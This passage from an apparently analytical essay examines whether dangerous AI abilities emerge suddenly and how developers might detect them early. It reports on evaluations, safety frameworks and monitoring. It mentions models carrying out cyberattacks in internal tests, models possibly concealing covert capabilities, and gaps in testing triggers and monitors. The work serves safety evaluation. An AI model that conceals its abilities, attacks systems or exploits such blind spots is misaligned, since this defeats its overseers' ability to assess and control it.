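| Average steps completed, one try per step | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 27 |
| Whole attack completed, one try per step | About 0% | 0.1% | 3% | 19% | 72% |
| Whole attack completed, three tries per step | 1% | 77% | 97% | Over 99% | Almost 100% |

The average number of steps completed rises long before the model completes the attack. People who track this average get an early warning when a model goes from 4 steps to 9, even though the completion rate barely changes. As with exact-match scoring, the completion rate can rise sharply without the model suddenly gaining any single skill.

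Retries make success possible earlier, but they don't always make it arrive more gradually. With three tries per step, the completion rate goes from 1% to 77% as the success rate of a single try rises from 50% to 80%. With one try, the same improvement requires a rise from 87% to a little over 99%. Although that range is narrower, crossing it means cutting the failure rate by a factor of more than 16, compared with 2.5 when the model has three tries. If training halves the failure rate at regular intervals, the model that can retry will therefore improve more suddenly. Partial success and the variety of targets are stronger reasons than retries to expect gradual improvement.

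A smooth average trend is more reassuring about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. Cyberattacks vary in how much damage they do, and an attacker who fails can often try again within minutes. With a biological weapon, a single success could be catastrophic, so a smooth rise in the average over many projects would offer little comfort. But laboratory work takes time, materials and practical skill that a model cannot supply through text alone, so a sudden gain in a model's knowledge might raise the danger only slightly until people remove the other obstacles.

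### Cyber, software and biology trends

Published trends are a partial test of these two accounts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of testing, and the news site DIGIT reports some of its software results. AISI and METR track the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI*, a 2026 essay, summarises METR's estimates for software tasks.

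| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Hour-long software tasks completed | Below 5% in about 2023 | Over 40% in 2025 |
| Doubling time of the cyber time horizon | 8 months, estimated in November 2025 | 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026 |
| Doubling time of the software time horizon | 7 months over 2019–2025 | 4 months from 2024 onwards |

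Most of this looks like fast but fairly regular progress. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out. A steady trend can still produce large changes between releases. At that rate, the time horizon becomes 2.4 times as long in six months, so a developer that releases a model twice a year may find that its autumn model succeeds at a task its spring model failed. Because the time horizon combines success rates over many tasks, its trend could also hide sudden gains on single tasks.

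Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's cyber doubling times predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. When AISI calculated the software doubling time from METR's data, adding Mythos Preview changed it only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This is the closest published case of a dangerous ability improving faster than a broader measure, although adding one model has a limited effect on a fitted trend.

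The size of the break is uncertain, because both models were near the top of the range that AISI's tasks can measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

These comparisons are all between different models, but AISI also tested two versions of the same model. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

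The Cooling Tower result shows that an important ability can appear between two versions of a frontier model with the same name, but not that the model learned a skill suddenly. AISI does not say how much training separated the checkpoints, and a small gain in reliability at each step of the attack could have the same effect. A handful of failed attempts also would not rule out occasional success by the earlier checkpoint. Both simulated networks were undefended, and the model started with access to them, so a real attack would require more than success in these tests.

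The evidence on biology is much thinner. AISI found that models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not otherwise have done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) as saying that the company has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with biological tasks. These findings show that models have passed important thresholds, but we can't tell whether the improvement was gradual or sudden without a series of results on the same task.

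### ARC-AGI-3

A single benchmark score can change quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, puts a model into simple, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%.

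The rise from 1% to 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 would barely change a broad average. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, its evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks. In a plain average of that many scores, the rise adds about a third of a percentage point. Composite indices usually combine scores in more complicated ways, but one test among hundreds still has limited influence. Broad measures did improve faster during this period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but this change is far less abrupt than the one on ARC-AGI-3.

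Part of the leap came from memory rather than better puzzle-solving. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. An alternative setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

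| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When its reasoning was preserved, the model solved nearly everything at each of these levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% this way.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six.

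In this real example, the model lacked one component it needed for the task, and the software around it supplied that component. The weights did not change, so neither the training loss nor a comparison of checkpoints on the standard setup could have revealed what the model could do. Someone with a dangerous aim could also find better settings by chance after a developer has finished its tests. However, puzzle games are not dangerous, and the scores do not show when during training the Astra models learned to solve them.

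### Judging risk by what models cannot do

For the best-known dangers, the fourth premise is false as stated, because AISI, METR and the developers all test for them. But a test can still miss a new ability if it is too easy to show further progress, or if testers have not found the settings that bring the ability out. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities, though it still judged the model to be roughly on trend. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* reports that METR also tried and failed to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon that month. The title of a November update from METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as rapidly improving and "harder to measure".

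These difficulties matter because some judgements that a model is safe rest on what it cannot do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not search independently for new capabilities.

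Earlier METR reviews relied partly on the absence of surprises. In a review that METR (2026) summarised in May, it found Anthropic's own evidence on the risk of automated research inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in a key field. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without "dramatic new capability demonstrations".

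A lack of user reports is stronger evidence that a capability is absent when users would be likely to discover it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If weeks of use would reveal the ability 80% of the time, a lack of reports lowers that chance to about 1%. If use would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4%. Millions of users will probably notice if a model becomes much better at programming. They are less likely to notice an ability that safeguards block, that few people would try to use, or that the model conceals. Anthropic's August report lists this last possibility as a separate limitation, saying that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

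An argument from limited capability is still reasonable if a model is far from being able to do the dangerous task. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. It had seen the model misread nuanced instructions, choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. A model with several such weaknesses would need to overcome most of them, so one sudden gain would probably not be enough. In the ten-step example, a model with eight skills that gains a ninth still completes the task only 3% of the time. The argument is much weaker for a model that lacks only one skill, and benchmark averages cannot show whether a model lacks one skill or several.

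Incidents can also reveal what tests have missed. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests. These incidents led to the higher rating even though capability was growing less dramatically than before. Anthropic described its most capable internal model at the time as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

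METR later had much greater access to Anthropic's data when it examined the risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research. This speedup can grow without any sudden jump, so even gradual progress may pass a warning level months before evaluators recognise it.

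## How a hidden change could be detected early

Developers have several ways to look for a new ability before it shows up in benchmark averages or in an incident. Some methods require them to name the ability first. To count how often a model breaks into a test network, for example, developers have to think of network attacks and build the network. Other methods search a large set of measurements for any change, and people then work out what the change means.

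| Method | Must somebody name the ability first? | What it needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking thousands of test questions separately | No, but the set must include relevant questions | Many checkpoints and strict statistics | A lasting change on a few questions |
| Trying one task thousands of times | Yes | Cheap attempts and automatic marking | Success rates far below 1% |
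| Fine-tuning weaker models | Yes | Worked examples and models of several strengths | The loss at which the ability should appear |
| Progress measures and attention patching | Yes | A known mechanism, or a model that already has the ability | Parts of a mechanism that does not work yet |
| Scanning weights or attention for changes | No | Access to the model's internals and people to interpret them | Internal changes of unknown meaning |

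### False alarms among thousands of questions

The most direct way to find a step hidden in an average is to record the loss on every test question at every checkpoint and check each record for a change. But so many checks will produce many false alarms. At the 1% significance level, a test has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a change when there is none, so comparing two checkpoints on 10,000 questions will produce about 100 false alarms if nothing has changed.

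Suppose the model learned something between the two checkpoints that affected 20 of the questions, and the test catches 80% of real changes. The list of alarms will then contain 16 real changes and about 100 false ones.

Searching over time as well produces more false alarms. A change-point test, like the one Gallistel and colleagues ran on pigeons, considers every point in a record as a possible change. If a question with no real change gets 100 independent checks at the 1% level, it has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so about 6,300 of 10,000 such questions would be flagged. The threshold therefore has to allow for the whole search. One way is to simulate records with realistic noise and no jump, as Harris did for rats, and choose a threshold that only 1% of them cross at any point.

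Stricter rules can remove most of the remaining false alarms.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Expected false alarms, 10,000 unchanged questions |
|---|---|
| One question passes the test at the 1% level | 100 |
| The same question passes again in an independent retest | 1 |
| One question passes at the one-in-a-million level | 0.01 |
| At least 3 of 20 questions on the same skill pass at the 1% level | 0.5 |

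The one-in-a-million rule misses small changes because a change has to be about twice as large to pass. Grouping questions by skill is more promising. If a new skill affects all 20 questions in a group, but so weakly that each has only a 30% chance of passing the test, there is a 96% chance that at least three will pass.

These figures assume that false alarms on different questions are independent, which they often aren't. A change in how a model formats its answers can shift hundreds of scores at once, even if the model hasn't learned anything. Grouping also requires knowing which questions share a skill. POLCA, the method that splits each token's loss by direction of weight change, could suggest groups without anyone naming the skills, but its developers have tried it only on very small models. No statistical rule will detect that a model has learned an unusual laboratory technique if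 no question in the set depends on it.

### How often a checkpoint lands inside a transition

Suppose that a transition lasts w steps, that checkpoints are s steps apart, and that the transition is equally likely to start anywhere between two checkpoints. If w is smaller than s, the chance that a checkpoint catches the transition partway is

w/s = 1,000/10,000 = 0.1

for a transition of 1,000 steps and checkpoints 10,000 steps apart. In nine cases out of ten, the skill will be absent at one checkpoint and complete at the next. To be sure of one checkpoint inside the transition, a developer would have to save one every 1,000 steps, and to be sure of three, about every 333.

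A checkpoint that happens to fall inside the transition gives little warning, because on average only 500 steps of the transition remain. When no checkpoint falls inside it, the next test comes an average of 4,500 steps after the skill is complete. Closely spaced checkpoints can show how suddenly an ability arrived, and a developer who discovers an ability late can use them to date it. But early warning requires a measurement that changes before the ability does.

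Some developers have spaced their tests by computing power instead of training steps. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's original pledge to evaluate its models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a developer that uses three times as much computing power with algorithms three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold.

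Within a single run, where the algorithm stays the same, doubling the compute means doubling the number of steps. If the last test comes at the end of the run, a doubling rule requires no other test in the second half. In the earlier example of a skill that develops between steps 90,000 and 110,000, tests at every doubling would catch the change in progress about 29% of the time, and tests at every quadrupling about 14%.

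### Testing intervals in the 2026 safety frameworks

The main frontier developers now rely less on compute triggers. In October 2024, Anthropic set its interval for comprehensive assessments at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. The time limit had been three months, which Anthropic had found too short for thorough testing. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions that rule only in its changelog. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

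The risk-assessment process in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties testing to events rather than to a fixed interval or compute multiple. Google assesses dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external release. After later rounds of post-training, it checks whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

OpenAI's rules are looser about timing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout" a model's lifecycle and requires a set of evaluations before deployment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company also commits to reconsidering its published reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company wants tests it can run more often because it can now improve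 models frequently, sometimes without a major new training run.

If a company tested only every six months, it would have about a one in 13 chance of catching a two-week transition while it was under way. If it tested every three months, the chance would be about two in 13. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's intervals apply to reports, and both companies test more often than that.

A more serious weakness is that some of the triggers depend on noticing the change first. Anthropic begins its extra analyses when it judges that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous. Google's check for material changes draws on a model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, which a narrow new skill might barely affect. Google's framework also allows, but does not require, a lighter version of its tests for specific threats at this stage, which would be more likely to find such a skill.

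Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels, to warn that a model may reach a danger level before the next full assessment. This works if the ability grows slowly enough to stay between the two levels for some time. In the earlier example of a task that needs ten skills, the chance of success goes from 3% to 60% when the model learns the last skill, so an alert at 20% would come no earlier than an alarm at 50%.

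Another trigger would be a limit based on loss, as Pachocki proposed. Developers would commit not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But an ability gained later, during reinforcement learning, would not set off the trigger.

Tests during development can still give useful warning of an ability that developers are already looking for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches its "Critical" level, whatever the release plans. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company determined that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. The evidence was preliminary, but OpenAI acted before release.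 It extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, partly because of this finding and partly because of a separate security incident. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

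### Measuring success rates far below 1%

If a model completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts will record no successes 99% of the time. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) proposed PassUntil, a method in which the tester keeps generating and marking answers until the model has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Harder tasks get more attempts, so in principle the method can measure any success rate above zero.

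The extra attempts can reveal progress that ordinary testing misses. Take the earlier example of exact-match scoring on a 20-token answer with independent errors.

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right, about one attempt in | 1,000,000 | 27,000 | 1,250 | 87 |
| Chance of any success in 100 attempts | 0.01% | 0.4% | 8% | 69% |
| Chance of any success in 30,000 attempts | 3% | 67% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

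With 100 attempts, a tester would probably see no successes until the model got nearly 80% of tokens right. With 30,000 attempts, the first successes would probably appear at about 60%.

Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2 to save computing power, so the estimate for any single task is very rough. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and r is 1, the first success has a 5% chance of coming within about 500 attempts and a 5% chance of taking more than 30,000. The estimate r/K is also too high on average, because a lucky early success gives a very large value. At this success rate, the estimate averages about nine times the true rate when r is 1 and twice the true rate when r is 2. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias, but requires at least two successes.

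A rare success can also be a lucky guess. If the answer is a number from 0 to 999, random guessing will find it once in 1,000 attempts on average. Testers therefore need tasks whose answers are almost impossible to guess, or a comparison with a model that clearly lacks the ability.

Repeated sampling is too expensive for many dangerous tasks. AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview 2.5 million tokens per task, and at that rate 30,000 attempts would take 75 billion tokens. Experiments in a real laboratory would be even slower. Repeated sampling works best for short tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing one step of an attack.

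Repeated sampling also can't warn of a true step, because it can't detect a skill that is still entirely missing. In the parity problems, for example, a network that has found only two of the three digits gains nothing from extra attempts. The method does detect abilities that exist in a weak or unreliable form, which may include many dangerous ones.

### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. It can bring out an ability in models that would otherwise be too weak to show it. Snell and colleagues use this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) to forecast when stronger models will have the ability without fine-tuning.

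They fine-tune models of several strengths on different numbers of examples, D. For each D, they assume that the score stays at a base level until the model's pretraining loss, L, is low enough, and then rises in a straight line. In simplified form,

score = B + A × max(0, E(D) − L)

where B is the base level, A is the slope and E(D) is the loss at which the ability emerges. The more examples the models get, the higher the loss at which they can already do the task. Snell and colleagues fit a curve to E(D), which they call an emergence law, and extend it to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt.

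Suppose that the ability emerges at these losses:

| Fine-tuning examples | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at which the ability emerges | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Suppose the developer's best model has a loss of 2.38 and can't do the task from a few examples, but the pattern suggests that a model with a loss below 2.3 could. If the developer expects the next model to reach 2.25, they know to prepare for the ability before training begins.

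The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve outside the measured range. In the example, each tenfold cut in the number of examples lowers the threshold by 0.1. If the last cut lowered it by 0.2 instead, the ability would emerge at 2.2, and the next model would still lack it. On standard benchmarks, Snell and colleagues could sometimes predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That is enough to help plan one new model, but not several generations.

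The method is harder to use for dangerous abilities because it needs worked examples of the task, and a large collection of worked examples of weapon design would itself be dangerous. The forecast is also based on pretraining loss, so it can be wrong if reinforcement learning adds the ability later. The fine-tuning results still matter if the forecast fails, because if a weak model can do something harmful after training on 1,000 examples, anyone who can fine-tune that model may be able to get the same result.

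Another way to forecast an ability is to test simpler tasks that tend to improve before it does. Berti and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such proxy tasks and found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. But, as in the ten-skill example, a model can do well on nine proxies and still lack the tenth skill.

### Turning internal measures into warnings

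Progress measures tracked the rotation mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' small network long before its answers to new problems improved. To use such a measure as a warning in a large model, researchers would need to:

1. Work out the mechanism behind the ability in a model that already has it.
2. Find the same mechanism while it is still forming in a new model, where different heads and weights may carry it out.
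3. Show over many training runs that the measure rises well before the ability appears.
4. Find out how often it rises when no ability follows.

Nanda and colleagues completed the first step for modular addition. The third and fourth steps require repeated runs, which are too expensive at frontier scale. Researchers could carry out those steps on small models, but they would have to assume that large models develop the same mechanism in the same way.

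Attention patching has a similar problem. Baherwani and colleagues took their attention patterns from a later checkpoint, which would not exist yet during a live training run. Patterns from another model would be hard to use instead, because a head that does a job in one model may have no counterpart in the same position in the other.

A developer might check whether a model is close to acquiring an ability by fine-tuning a copy of the current checkpoint until it can do the task, then copying its attention patterns back into the original. The two would share nearly all their weights, so their attention heads should still correspond. If copying the patterns of a few heads were enough to make the original succeed, it might be close to acquiring the ability. The developer would still need to name the task in advance and run trials in small models to learn whether "close" means 1,000 training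 steps or 100,000.

### Searching without a target

Researchers can scan a model's internals for any sudden change without having to name an ability. One possible measure is the entropy of each attention head, which is high when the head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. The entropy is 2.77 (ln 16) for a head that attends equally to 16 tokens and 1.10 (ln 3) for one that attends equally to three. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, the entropy of two heads fell sharply when the network learned one part of the problem.

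The loss on that part fell at the same time, so entropy would have given no advance warning there. It could still point to a change that doesn't show up in the average loss of a larger model. But large models have many heads, so false alarms would again be a problem. A head that has become more focused may only have learned where sentences end, and people would have to examine each alarm to find out what the head now does.

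Another approach is to watch what models do during training. When OpenAI trains its more capable models by reinforcement learning with tools, it now uses simple detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. The detectors pass possible problems to slower, more sophisticated automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The staged design reduces false alarms in the same way as retesting a question. It can catch a model using an ability that nobody thought to test, but only if the model uses that ability during training and the result looks like one of these harms.

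A search without a target can only produce a suspicion. If 15 questions about the same laboratory method improve together, somebody has to read them, guess what the model has learned, write new questions and test the model many times on the related dangerous task. That takes days or weeks, during which the company may already be using the model.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that would leave time for this. The developer would regularly save checkpoints during training and send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each one. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, it could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime, because a rule that stopped it would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints. The rule would cover a family of models once any of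 its checkpoints was "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. If developers judged that by benchmark averages, a model with one new dangerous skill might never have to wait at all.
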